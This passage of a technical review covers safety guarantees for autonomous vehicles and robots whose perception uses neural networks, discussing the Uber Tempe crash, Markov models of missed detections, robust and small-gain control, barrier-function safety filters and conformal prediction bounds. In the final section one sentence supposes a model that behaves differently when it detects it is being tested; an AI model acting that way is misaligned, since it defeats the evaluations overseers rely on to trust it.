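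The system therefore did not recognise an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do to prevent sudden manoeuvres after false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car had been 74 m from the point of collision, and it could have stopped in a little over 40 m even within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

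The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Perception was only part of the failure, but the crash shows why counting missed detections is not enough to evaluate it. The system had detected an object in plenty of time, so a test of detection alone could have scored it well. The wrong labels were dangerous because a rule elsewhere in the software discarded the tracking history. Uber later changed that rule.

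### Putting the errors into a simulator

Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure with a perception error model, which replaces the sensors and the network by giving the driving software the true state of a simulated world plus an error. The error can include missed objects and wrong positions, and its distribution can depend on an object's location, the light and earlier errors. In one test, the simulated car detected a jaywalker in every frame but sometimes failed to link the detection to earlier ones. As the probability of losing this link approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the jaywalker's speed and did not brake.

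In another test, the car followed a vehicle to a red light while the detector switched at random between detecting it and missing it. Collisions fell as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the misses mattered much more, and the car could often avoid a collision despite frequent misses if each was short. The dangerous pattern therefore depends on the task. Short misses did little harm when the obstacle stayed directly ahead, but repeated losses of tracking were dangerous when the car had to predict a crossing path.

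The researchers invented the error patterns used in these experiments, so the results show which patterns matter but not how often real detectors produce them. The driving software also had its own faults. It failed one test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, even when the position errors were small or zero.

### Misses as a Markov chain

Simulation can't cover every sequence of errors, so Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, prove results about all the sequences their model can produce. They describe the detector by a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next change depends only on the present state. In the simplest case the states are "detected" and "missed". They represent measurement noise with a Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Its steps are independent,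 so the model can represent misses that persist but not noise that is correlated over time.

Let *x* be the car's deviation from its desired gap and speed. In detector state *i*, it changes according to

d*x* = *A*ᵢ*x* d*t* + *W*ᵢ d*w*

where *A*ᵢ combines the car's motion with the controller's response, and *W*ᵢ d*w* is the effect of noise. The average squared deviation stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices *P*ᵢ such that, for every state *i*,

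*A*ᵢᵀ*P*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ*A*ᵢ + Σⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ*P*ⱼ < 0

where *q*ᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from state *i* to state *j*. Each matrix *P*ᵢ defines a way of measuring the size of the deviation. The condition requires this size to shrink on average in every state, after allowing for switches and leaving aside the noise.

A case with a single number shows what this involves. Suppose the deviation shrinks at rate *a* while the detector works and grows at rate *b* while it misses. Misses begin at rate *λ* and end at rate *μ*. The condition then becomes

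*μ* > 2*b* and *a*(*μ* − 2*b*) > *bλ*

Let *a* and *b* both be 1 per second. The paper's car-following example uses the rates *λ* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4. With these rates, a miss lasts a quarter of a second on average, the detector misses 11% of the time, and the condition holds. If misses become ten times rarer and ten times longer, so that *λ* = 0.05 and *μ* = 0.4, the detector still misses 11% of the time, but the condition fails. Without noise, almost every run of this simple system would still eventually settle, but deviations during the rare long misses become so large that the average squared deviation grows without limit.

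Yan and colleagues also give a method for designing a controller that meets the condition. In their simulations, this controller and three common driving strategies all kept the following car stable when the detector missed 11% of the time. When they raised the miss rate to 43% and varied the lead car's speed, only their controller kept the following car stable. The comparison somewhat favours their controller, because the simulated misses came from the same kind of Markov chain that the design method assumes.

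A bounded average is also weaker than a guarantee against crashes. If the desired gap is 5 m and the typical (root-mean-square) deviation is 0.5 m, the bound alone implies only that the chance of a 5 m deviation at a given moment is at most 1%.

The team's companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), divides time into steps and adds a bias of limited size. The stability condition is similar, with probabilities of switching at each step in place of rates:

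Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ*A*ᵢᵀ*P*ⱼ*A*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ < 0

Bias of this kind moves the point where the car settles but does not make the system unstable. If the sensor reads 1.2 m too long, a controller that holds a measured gap of 5 m will settle at a true gap of 3.8 m.

The detector in this paper's example misses 40% of the time, but each miss is usually short. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a miss continues to the next step with probability 0.7. The average miss therefore lasts about a thirtieth of a second, and the chance that a miss lasts half a second is about 3 in 100 million. The simulated bias is also small, at 0.01 on a desired gap of 5, presumably in metres. The new controller worked and a standard driver model did not, but this is little evidence of how the controller would handle long misses or large biases.

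Both examples also assume that during a miss the controller loses the other car's position but keeps receiving its relative speed. In Tempe, Uber's system instead had the pedestrian's position but repeatedly lost her speed. The switching rates do not depend on the car's own position, so in the model braking late cannot make the next miss more likely. The engineer must also know the rates and the noise level in advance, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive because both may vary with weather, traffic and light.

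A two-state chain can also underestimate the probability of very long misses. In the ten-frame example, the probability that a given 100 frames are all misses is 0.01 × 0.9⁹⁹, about 3 in 10 million. If 1 car in 1,000 is of a type that the detector never recognises, the true probability is at least 1 in 1,000. A third state for unrecognisable cars would fix this if the engineer knew how common they were.

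### Controllers built from test results

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method for designing controllers that choose among a few actions. The method uses the perception network's error rates, measured in tests. In one example, a robot stops at a waypoint, and a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course with another moving machine. The robot then either proceeds or waits. On 49,000 simulated test cases, the network recognised 91% of the collision courses and 78% of the safe ones.

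DeepDECS puts these rates into a Markov model of the journey. It then searches for the waiting probabilities that give the best trade-offs between travel time and safety, while keeping the chance of a collision-free journey at 90% or more.

The method can also use checks that run alongside the network, such as whether its confidence is at least 80%. If a quarter of encounters are collision courses, as the model assumes, Bayes' rule gives a 1.8% chance that a confident prediction of "safe" is wrong, and a 9.6% chance for an unconfident one. The controller can therefore proceed when the network is confident and wait when it isn't. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check can never make the best available controller worse, since a controller can always ignore it. This is correct within the model, but with few test cases a useless check might look informative by chance.

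They call the network's error aleatory because the network does not learn while in use, though more training might still reduce the error. More importantly, the model draws a fresh error each time the network predicts, using only the true situation and the measured error rates. The network misses about 9.5% of collision courses, so if the robot checks twice while on one, the model gives two misses in a row a probability of 0.9%. If the same angle of approach causes both misses, the probability could be as high as 9.5%. The second application, a system that alerts inattentive drivers, has the same weakness. If the network misreads one driver's eye movements, it may do so for the whole 45-minute trip, but the model treats the mistakes as separate events that tend to average out.

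The guarantees also require test data that represent the conditions of use. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that then has to work in snow. They suggest monitoring for such changes and repeating the design with new data.

### Error models that depend on conditions

Error rates for a few categories are coarse, because errors often vary smoothly with distance or light. A Gaussian process can describe this variation. It is a probability distribution over curves, in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution and nearby points usually have similar values. An engineer can use it to estimate a network's error under conditions between those tested, with a standard deviation for each estimate.

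Suppose a network estimates the gap to the car ahead, and an engineer wants to know how its bias changes with the height of the sun. Before testing, the engineer assumes a bias of zero at every height, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a correlation of exp(−*d*²/200) between the biases at two heights *d* degrees apart. Careful tests with the sun at 10° then show that the network overestimates the gap by 1.2 m. At 15°, the engineer's model predicts a bias of 1.06 m with a standard deviation of 0.47 m. At 40°, it predicts almost exactly what the engineer assumed at the start, a bias of zero with a standard deviation of 1 m, so its stated uncertainty far from the test conditions is only as reliable as that initial assumption.

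A second Gaussian process can describe how the random noise varies with conditions, an approach that Paul Goldberg, Christopher Williams and Christopher Bishop introduced in the 1990s. A Kalman filter can then give the network's readings less weight in bad light. If the filter's estimate of the gap has a standard deviation of 1 m, the filter moves that estimate 80% of the way towards a new reading when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, but only 20% of the way when it is 2 m.

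This handles errors that depend on the scene, but only through the features the engineer included. The model also needs the true conditions, which the car may be able to estimate only with the same network. If the gap is 20 m and the network estimates 40 m, the software will look up the error for 40 m. The noise is also still independent from frame to frame unless the engineer models how errors persist.

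### Is this old news to control theory?

A control theorist could object that engineers solved these problems long ago. The textbook treatment of noise with memory is to add the error to the list of unknown quantities. If each error carries over 90% of the last one, the filter uses the rule

*e*ₖ₊₁ = 0.9*e*ₖ + new noise

and estimates *e* along with the gap. Lost measurements are familiar too. In 2004 Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues proved that when a system is unstable, a Kalman filter's expected squared error stays bounded only if measurements arrive often enough. Yan and colleagues themselves cite earlier work on lost messages between vehicles. Their companion paper nevertheless calls AI-based systems significantly different from traditional control structures, on the grounds that those often assume perfect measurements. As a claim about control theory in general this is unconvincing, since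 the Kalman filter has handled noisy measurements since 1960.

The objection is right about the mathematics, because these methods are extensions by this report's test. They let errors depend on the past or on conditions, but they still represent uncertainty with probability distributions, update those distributions by the usual rules, and evaluate a controller by expected results or the probability of failure. The limited bias in the companion paper is an exception, but it comes from the equally old tradition of bounded errors.

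But the old methods need information that a learned detector may not supply. The receiver on a wireless link can detect that an expected message is missing. A detector trained without any stopped cars gives the same output for a stopped car as for an empty road, so the controller has no signal to switch to its rule for misses. Estimating the error as an additional unknown has a similar limit. With one sensor, a gap of 20 m and a constant bias of 1.2 m produce the same readings as a gap of 21.2 m and no bias. No filter can distinguish the two cases without another instrument or some prior knowledge of the bias.

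The rates are also hard to measure. If a detector misses 1% of frames in runs that average ten frames, a test of 100,000 frames contains about 1,000 misses but only about 100 runs from which to estimate run length. Raising the probability that a miss continues from 0.9 to 0.95, with the overall rate still at 1%, makes the detector 14 times as likely to miss all of 50 given consecutive frames. A software update or a change of season can make the measured rates out of date.

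Engineers can treat the rates as unknown and update them with Bayes' rule, but they need a justified model of how the rates change. Without one, they can instead bound the error, either by analysing the network, as Wang, Huang and colleagues do in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, or by using a record of the network's past errors.

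## Robust control with learned components

Robust control guards against every error or model in a set, so it needs no probabilities. This is attractive for learned perception, where long misses and other rare errors are hard to measure. Control theorists took up robust control in the late 1970s and the 1980s, after finding that controllers designed with a probabilistic model could be dangerously fragile.

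### Optimal but fragile

In the 1970s, the leading method for controlling a machine with noisy sensors was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, estimates the state with a Kalman filter, and picks the actions with the lowest expected cost. If the controller can measure every state variable exactly, it needs no filter, and the optimal design keeps the machine stable even when an actuator has only about half its expected strength. Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) showed that controllers with the filter have no guaranteed safety margin, although engineers had hoped for a similar one.

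Doyle's counterexample has only two state variables. Let *m* be the actuator's true strength divided by its strength in the model, so that *m* = 1 if the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0

where *d* grows with the noise acting on the plant and *f* with the penalty that the designer puts on deviations. If *d* and *f* are both 10, the loop goes unstable once the actuator is more than 1% stronger than the model assumes. Larger values shrink this tolerance without limit.

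The noise model in the example is correct, but the design fails because it is optimal for one exact plant and does not account for uncertainty about that plant. To make the controller more cautious, Doyle suggested designing the filter with some fictitious noise added, which amounts to using a noise distribution that nobody believes is accurate.

Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they run, had a related weakness. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) traced it to how these controllers learn. A typical one multiplies its tracking error by a signal from the plant, adds up the product over time to get a new setting, and multiplies that setting by the signal again. If the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a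 constant part, which adds up to steady growth in the setting. A disturbance of fixed size, such as the hum of mains electricity, can therefore keep raising the controller's gain.

Every physical machine also has fast vibrations and delays that its model omits. The rising gain eventually excites them, and the loop goes unstable. Earlier stability proofs did not cover this case because they applied only when designers knew enough about the plant's structure to rule out such dynamics. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, and their paper prompted much further research. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, describes a later remedy that keeps the adjustable settings inside a fixed boundary. It works for linear plants whose state the controller can measure.

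Robust control replaced the single probability distribution with a set, such as every plant whose actuator strength is within 20% of the model's. The designer looks for one controller that keeps all of them stable. Later versions also use sets of probability distributions. This was a new framework compared with LQG control, because it changed both the representation of uncertainty and the decision rule. It was also an extension of the bounded-error tradition. Engineers had calculated with bounded noise since the 1960s, and they now also bounded errors that depend on the machine's own behaviour. This extension was partly a revival, since designers in the 1940s already checked how far a loop's gain could change before the loop became unstable.

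Control theorists moved to sets because sets gave them guarantees they could calculate. They didn't have to prove that probability couldn't represent the problem. A probabilist could have put a distribution on the actuator's strength too, though the optimisation would have been much harder. Researchers who want a new theory for learned components could make the same kind of practical case, but they would have to show that their theory gives better guarantees.

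### Errors that grow with the deviation

Perception errors can grow in a feedback loop, as in the lane-keeping example. The small-gain condition, which George Zames published in a general form in 1966, gives a limit on this growth.

Suppose a car should stay in the centre of its lane. Let |*x*| be its largest distance from the centre during a run, and |*e*| its largest perception error. The controller turns errors into deviations at most *g* times as large, so |*x*| ≤ *g*|*e*|. The perception error is at most *e*₀ in the centre and grows by at most *L* metres for each metre of deviation, so |*e*| ≤ *e*₀ + *L*|*x*|. Putting the two together gives

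|*x*| ≤ *ge*₀ + *gL*|*x*|

and if *gL* is below 1,

|*x*| ≤ *ge*₀ / (1 − *gL*)

This ignores the car's starting position and other disturbances, such as wind.

With *g* = 2, *e*₀ = 0.1 m and *L* = 0.3, the car stays within 0.5 m of the centre. An error of 0.1 m causes a deviation of up to 0.2 m, which allows an error of 0.16 m, which causes a deviation of up to 0.32 m, and so on. Each step adds less than the one before, and the deviation never exceeds 0.5 m. With *L* = 0.5, each step adds another 0.2 m, so there is no bound.

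The bound rises steeply as *L* nears this threshold, from 1 m at *L* = 0.4 to 2 m at 0.45 and 10 m at 0.49. An engineer who slightly underestimates *L* may therefore get a bound that is far too small. However, a loop with *gL* above 1 can still be stable, because the condition assumes that every error pushes the car in the direction that worsens the next error. Engineers can also lower *g* by making the controller respond less strongly to each reading, but then the car corrects real deviations more slowly.

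### A network as a bounded nonlinearity

The small-gain condition uses only the size of an error. When the learned component is the controller, engineers may also know something about the shape of its response, which they can express as a quadratic constraint.

Suppose a deviation *x* grows by 20% at each step without control, and a neural network subtracts a correction *u*, so that the next deviation is 1.2*x* − *u*. All that the engineer knows about the network is that *u* always lies between 0.5*x* and *x*. This is the same as knowing that

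(*u* − 0.5*x*)(*x* − *u*) ≥ 0

because the two factors have the same sign only when *u* is between those limits. To prove stability, the engineer has to show that *x*² falls at every step. Adding twice the constraint to the change in *x*² gives

(1.2*x* − *u*)² − *x*² + 2(*u* − 0.5*x*)(*x* − *u*) = −*u*² + 0.6*xu* − 0.56*x*²

The right-hand side is negative unless *x* and *u* are both zero. The constraint term on the left is never negative, so the change in *x*² must be negative. The deviation therefore shrinks whatever the network does within its limits.

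Engineers can treat the units inside a network the same way. If a unit replaces negative inputs with zero, its input *s* and output *v* always satisfy *v* ≥ 0, *v* ≥ *s* and *v*(*v* − *s*) = 0. Engineers write these constraints for every unit, and a computer searches for multipliers, like the 2 above, that make the whole sum negative.

Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer published a general form of this approach in 1997, so it was available when researchers wanted to analyse neural-network controllers. Searching for a proof takes a lot of computation for large networks. The search can also fail when the network is safe, because the constraints also allow unsafe functions. The proof also needs a mathematical description of the control loop, which is a problem if the loop includes a camera, because nobody has an equation for how an image of a street depends on the car's position. For vision,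 bounding the error in the network's output is usually more practical.

### Staying near the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues did this in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) for a machine with a camera and known, linear dynamics. To their knowledge, theirs was the first such guarantee for vision-based control.

Their argument joins two claims that depend on each other. If the machine stays close to states in the training data, its perception errors stay small. If its perception errors stay small, a suitable controller keeps it close to those states. The small-gain condition stops this from being circular. Here *L* limits how fast the error grows with distance from a training point, and *e*₀ is the largest error at the training points themselves. If the planned path strays from the training data by at most *n*, the real path strays by at most

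(*n* + *ge*₀) / (1 − *gL*)

as long as this distance is no greater than *r*, the radius within which the limit on the error's growth holds.

With the earlier numbers, if the plan strays 0.2 m from the training data, the machine stays within 1 m of that data. If the engineers had established *L* only out to 0.8 m, they would have no guarantee, even though *gL* is still 0.6. A plan that strays further therefore needs a gentler controller, a better network or more training data along the route.

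Dean and colleagues tested the method by having the controller make a simulated object follow a repeating path, using either simple synthetic images or dashboard views from CARLA, a driving simulator. For the driving images, they tried a small neural network with about 30,000 training examples and a conventional program that matches each view against about 200 reference images. Across 200 runs per test, controllers that met the small-gain condition stayed near the training data. Standard controllers, including an LQG design, drove the system away from the data until perception failed. The driving images were fairly realistic, but the dynamics were much simpler than a car's because the object's two coordinates moved independently.

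Dean and colleagues also proved that, for one class of systems, a weaker condition would not guarantee stability. If *gL* reaches 1, there is an error function with slope *L* that makes the loop unstable. The condition is therefore no stricter than necessary when the engineer knows only the slope, even though worst-case methods have a reputation for excessive caution. But a particular network may have a harmless error pattern with the same slope, in which case the engineer would give up performance unnecessarily.

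A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes that the image depends only on the machine's state, so the same position always produces the same view. Dean and colleagues say many of their results extend to disturbances that change the network's output by a limited amount, such as slight random noise in the pixels. Low sun can change the output much more, even when the car is exactly where it was during training.

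### Where the bound comes from

These theorems are only as reliable as the error bound engineers supply. For a network, engineers nearly always estimate that bound from data, which is hard because the maximum error depends on the rarest cases.

Dean and colleagues estimate *L* by sampling densely around every training point and taking the steepest slope observed. With four state variables and samples spaced a tenth of the sampling radius apart, this takes about 10,000 samples per training point. They then add a margin to allow for steeper slopes between the samples. Suppose the steepest observed slope is 0.3, the spacing is a tenth of the distance to the point with the steepest true slope, and the error can change by at most 1 m per metre between neighbouring points. Their formula then gives an upper limit on *L* of 0.43, which raises the small-gain bound from 0.5 m to 1.4 m. The limit of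 1 m per metre is itself an assumption about the network. They acknowledge that resampling the data, a common way to gauge an estimate's reliability, typically doesn't work for a maximum.

Later work shows that a fitted set can easily fail to meet a theorem's requirements. Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, argue that perception errors are often biased and have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. They describe the errors by a bounded set that need not be centred on zero. Their controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and replans. It keeps each plan far enough from every limit that the machine stays safe for all errors in the set.

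Niknejad and colleagues tested the controller on a small wheeled robot in an area two metres square. Software reduced each overhead camera image to a white block on a black background, and a network used the result to locate the robot. The error set extended about 5 cm either way along one axis and 7 cm along the other. On a combined measure of deviation and control effort, where lower is better, the new controller scored 9,020, which was 27% less than the 12,320 for a design that assumed normal noise. However, they report only one figure for each controller and note that the rival design depends heavily on how the engineer weights its goals. The measured bias was about 5 mm at most, so the experiment barely tested how the method handles bias.

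The theorem requires every error to lie inside the set, but Niknejad and colleagues built the set from 95% of their error data. The controller acts every 0.35 seconds, so if those data are typical, an error falls outside the set about once every seven seconds. The mismatch is larger in their simulation, where the random part of the error follows a Laplace distribution, which has no upper limit. With their settings, about 24% of readings fall outside the set. The estimates still stayed within reasonable limits. This is evidence for the design, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem's main assumption was false.

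In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) let the bound vary from place to place. They use a large pretrained vision network to extract features from each image, and train a small network to reduce these to a few numbers useful for control. They then fit a smooth curve that should lie above the remaining error at each state, and the planner uses it to choose routes where the camera works well. In a simulated car park with a partly hidden area, the car went around that area. A comparison controller that planned as if its observations were perfect drove through it, and its position estimate became much less certain.

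The car broke a safety limit in 1.6% of 750 simulated runs, against 6.5% with the comparison controller and 56% with a controller that sought good views but kept no safety margin. If the theorem's assumptions had held, the car would never have broken a limit, so at least one assumption must have failed in about 12 runs.

The most likely cause is the fitted curve, because the fitting procedure allows some errors above it in exchange for a tighter bound elsewhere. Leeman and colleagues checked the curve at 500 random states. With 50 calibration points, it covered the error at 91.4% of them, and with either 500 or 1,500 points, it covered 99%. Over the 30 steps of the parking task, 99% coverage gives only a 74% chance that no error exceeds the curve, if the errors are independent. Most errors above the curve evidently did no harm. A real robot also completed three runs in an office without leaving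 its predicted limits, but three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

### Widening the margin at run time

Defenders of robust control can reply that the bound can change. If the machine can detect that its perception has become less reliable, it can assume larger errors and act more cautiously.

Control barrier functions are a common way to do this. An engineer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the machine is safe, and limits how fast *h* may fall as it approaches zero. Suppose a car must keep at least 10 m from the vehicle ahead. The engineer could define *h* as the gap minus 10 m and let it fall by at most half its value per second. With a gap of 20 m, the car may close in at up to 5 m/s. At 12 m it may close in at up to 1 m/s, and at 10 m not at all. This example ignores the time needed to brake. A safety filter checks each action that the main controller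 proposes and replaces any that breaks the rule with the nearest action that doesn't.

If the perceived gap could be 1.2 m too long, the filter must use a gap of 18.8 m, which lowers the permitted closing speed to 4.4 m/s. Dean and others proposed a general version of this correction in 2021, but it needs a known limit on the error. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) makes the limit proportional to a score of how unfamiliar the current image or scan looks. The limit is that score multiplied by the largest ratio of actual error to score in the calibration data.

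In one simulation, a network trained to locate small round obstacles from laser scans was tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. A model racing car collided in 18% of the tests with an ordinary safety filter and in none of 1,000 runs with the adaptive margin. A simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid a cube in fog collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the adaptive one. By the rule for tests without failures, the collision rates with the adaptive margin in those conditions are below about 0.3% for the car and 3% for the robot, with 95% confidence.

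How often the racing car got stuck depended on the uncertainty score. When Yun and Azizan used the disagreement of an ensemble, the car got stuck in 66% of runs because the margin left it no acceptable way forward. With SCOD, a score that needs only one network and less computation, it got stuck in 4%. But with SCOD the true distance lay within the stated margin only 21% of the time. The car avoided every collision even though its error bound was usually wrong, so the lack of collisions does not show that the bound would protect it elsewhere. Yun and Azizan describe their assurances as empirical and do not prove that these assurances hold for unfamiliar scenes.

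Their calibration also discards examples with unusual scores before finding the largest ratio, because an example with a low score and a sizeable error would make every margin enormous. When they kept nearly all the examples, the share of runs in which the car reached its goal fell from 96% to 28%. This step is worrying because the discarded examples include cases where the network was wrong but the score was low, which are the cases in which a run-time margin fails.

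In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) leave the network and the controller unchanged and change the estimate that passes between them. They first use simulated driving to learn which true states could produce each network output. While the car is driving, their software finds the set of possible states and gives the controller the riskiest one. If the network reports a gap of 25 m and the possible gaps run from 18 to 27 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 18 m.

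They proved that this keeps the car safe if the true state is always in the set and the controller would be safe with perfect perception. The proof also assumes that any action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This assumption is reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for an 18 m gap also brakes hard enough for a 25 m one. It is harder to justify for steering, because a correction that suits a car left of the lane centre is wrong for one to the right of it.

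Miao and colleagues tested 54 simulated scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With real perception networks, it was unsafe in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the drive by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the researchers found from the logs that the true state had fallen outside the set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

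Of the 12 failures, nine involved one of the three steering methods, three involved another and none involved the third, although all three methods faced the same tracks and weather. This fits the small-gain picture, in which the harm from a perception error depends on the controller's response as well as on the error. It also suggests that changing the controller can sometimes help more than refining the bound.

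The reply is therefore partly convincing, but it makes safety depend on the monitor instead of the bound. A monitor is most reliable when it has independent evidence, such as data from a second type of sensor or two readings that no true gap could explain. A score computed from the same image as the estimate can miss an error for the same reason the network made it.

Even a perfect monitor cannot guarantee that the system has a safe response. In the small-gain formula, a wider margin can allow for a larger *e*₀, but if *gL* has reached 1, no margin is wide enough and the engineer has to change the controller or the network. In the barrier example, if the possible error rises to 10 m when the perceived gap is 20 m, the car must immediately stop closing the gap. A warehouse robot can usually do that, but a car in fast traffic may be unable to, and may create a new danger if it tries.

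Yun and Azizan's method extends the bounded-error tradition rather than introducing a new theory of uncertainty, as do the other methods for learned perception described here. Their method can widen a bound, whereas in ordinary set-membership estimation a reading can only rule possibilities out. But they fix the formula for the margin before the machine starts, so in effect they use a bound that depends on the image, and the filter still guards against every error within that bound. The difficulty is finding a bound that deserves trust. Leeman and colleagues mention conformal prediction as an alternative to their fitted curve, since it uses calibration data to set a bound with a chosen failure rate.

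## Conformal prediction: error bounds without a noise model

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to compute an error bound that holds with a chosen frequency. An engineer can use it without knowing how the network works or what distribution its errors follow. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing the method in the late 1990s.

### From past errors to a bound

Suppose a network estimates the gap to the car ahead, and an engineer has *n* calibration cases in which a better instrument also measured the gap. The network must not have trained on these cases. The engineer scores each case by the size of the network's error, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position

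*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉

where *a* is the accepted chance of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the bound for the next case. With *n* = 99 and *a* = 0.05, *k* is 95, so the engineer takes the 95th smallest score. If it is 1.4 m and the network next reports a gap of 20 m, the engineer concludes that the true gap is between 18.6 and 21.4 m.

The proof assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so past and future cases are alike. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each deal changes which cards are left.

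Suppose no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 positions when all the scores are sorted together. It falls within the bound exactly when its position is *k* or lower, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1). This is at least 1 − *a* because of how the engineer chose *k*, and in the example it is 95/100. Equal scores can only raise the probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, add that without ties the probability is at most 1 − *a* + 1/(*n* + 1), so the bound is only slightly more conservative than the engineer asked for.

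This argument does not depend on the network. The guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, but the bound will be wide. An engineer can also count a missed object as an infinite error. If five or more of the 99 cases contain a miss, the 95th smallest score is infinite, and there is no finite bound at that level.

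The bound is also infinite if there are too few cases, since *k* cannot exceed *n*. A finite bound requires at least 19 cases for a failure rate of 5%, but 999,999 for one in a million. Conformal prediction therefore needs a very large number of cases to bound rare failures, just as testing does to rule them out.

### Whole drives as cases

Successive camera frames are not exchangeable, because perception errors persist and, in a closed loop, affect later frames. Even a valid 95% bound for single frames would fail about once every two seconds at ten frames a second.

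One workaround is to compute a separate bound for each time step and divide the accepted failure rate among the steps. For a run of 90 steps and a total failure rate of 5%, this takes at least 1,799 calibration runs. With exactly 1,799 runs, each bound is the largest error seen at that step in those runs.

A better solution is to treat each drive as one case and score it by its largest error. If the drives are exchangeable, the 95th smallest of 99 such scores bounds every error in the next drive with 95% probability, however strongly the errors within a drive depend on one another. This requires more data, because a ten-minute drive contains 6,000 frames but counts as one case. The bound may also be loose, because it is based on the largest error in each drive but applies to every frame of the next one.

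### A separate bound for each region

Perception errors often depend on where a machine is or how fast it is moving. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses this to tighten the bound. It divides the possible states into *M* regions, scores each run by its largest error within each region, and computes a bound for every region at the stricter level 1 − *a*/*M*. The chance that an error exceeds the bound in at least one region is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is *M* × *a*/*M* = *a*, even if failures in different regions tend to occur together.

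Their test case is Mountain Car, a simulated car that is too weak to climb the right-hand slope of a valley and must first roll back up the left one to gain speed. A network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the true velocity. To make the task harder, the team blurred the images without training the network on blurred ones. They used 500 runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to compute the bounds. The two sets have to be separate because regions chosen to make the bounds small on one set of runs will look better on those runs than on new ones.

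Software then calculated the set of all states the car could reach if all errors stayed within their bounds. A smaller set makes it easier to prove that the car avoids unsafe states. The car's track is 1.8 units long.

| Type of bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| A bound that varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
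| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With a single error bound, the calculation could hardly locate the car, while the best regions cut the largest set by almost 90%. The position of the boundaries mattered as well as their number. Going from four equal regions to five more than doubled the largest set, from 0.230 to 0.520. Computing time rose because a set that straddles a boundary splits into branches, which the software must follow separately.

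The advantage over time-based bounds depends partly on tuning. In the team's longer follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, the time-based method had 200 tuning runs instead of 100, and its largest set was 0.177, still well above 0.115. The follow-up also let failure rates differ between regions, with a total of 5%, but this made little difference.

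Adding regions increases the data needed. With *M* = 10 and *a* = 0.05, the permitted failure rate per region is 0.5%, so each region needs at least 199 calibration trajectories through it. With fewer, its bound is infinite. If only one drive in 50 passes through a region, such as a tunnel exit facing the sun, a team would need about 10,000 drives to collect 199 that pass through it.

### What the 95% refers to

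The guarantee is an average over drives and doesn't apply to any particular one. If 1 drive in 20 is into low sun, a 95% bound could fail on all of those drives and hold on all the others. The engineer can calibrate low-sun drives separately, but has to know that low sun matters and have data from enough of those drives. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 95% for every exact combination of conditions unless its bounds are often infinite.

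The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. With 99 drives, there is a 5% chance that the bound covers less than 91% of future drives. An engineer who has only one set may prefer to be 95% confident that the bound covers at least 95% of drives. This takes at least 59 drives, with the largest score as the bound, by the same calculation as for testing without a failure.

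### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails if the calibration drives were in summer and the next one is in winter, or if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The effect depends on the size of the change, which can be measured by the total-variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that coverage falls by no more than about this distance. If low sun was absent from calibration and now occurs in 30% of drives, the distance is at least 0.3, and a 95% guarantee may shrink to 65%.

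If the engineer can limit the distance in advance, the correction is simple. For a distance of at most 0.02, a bound computed at 97% still covers 95% of the new cases. But somebody has to justify the 0.02, just as somebody has to justify the error bounds in robust control.

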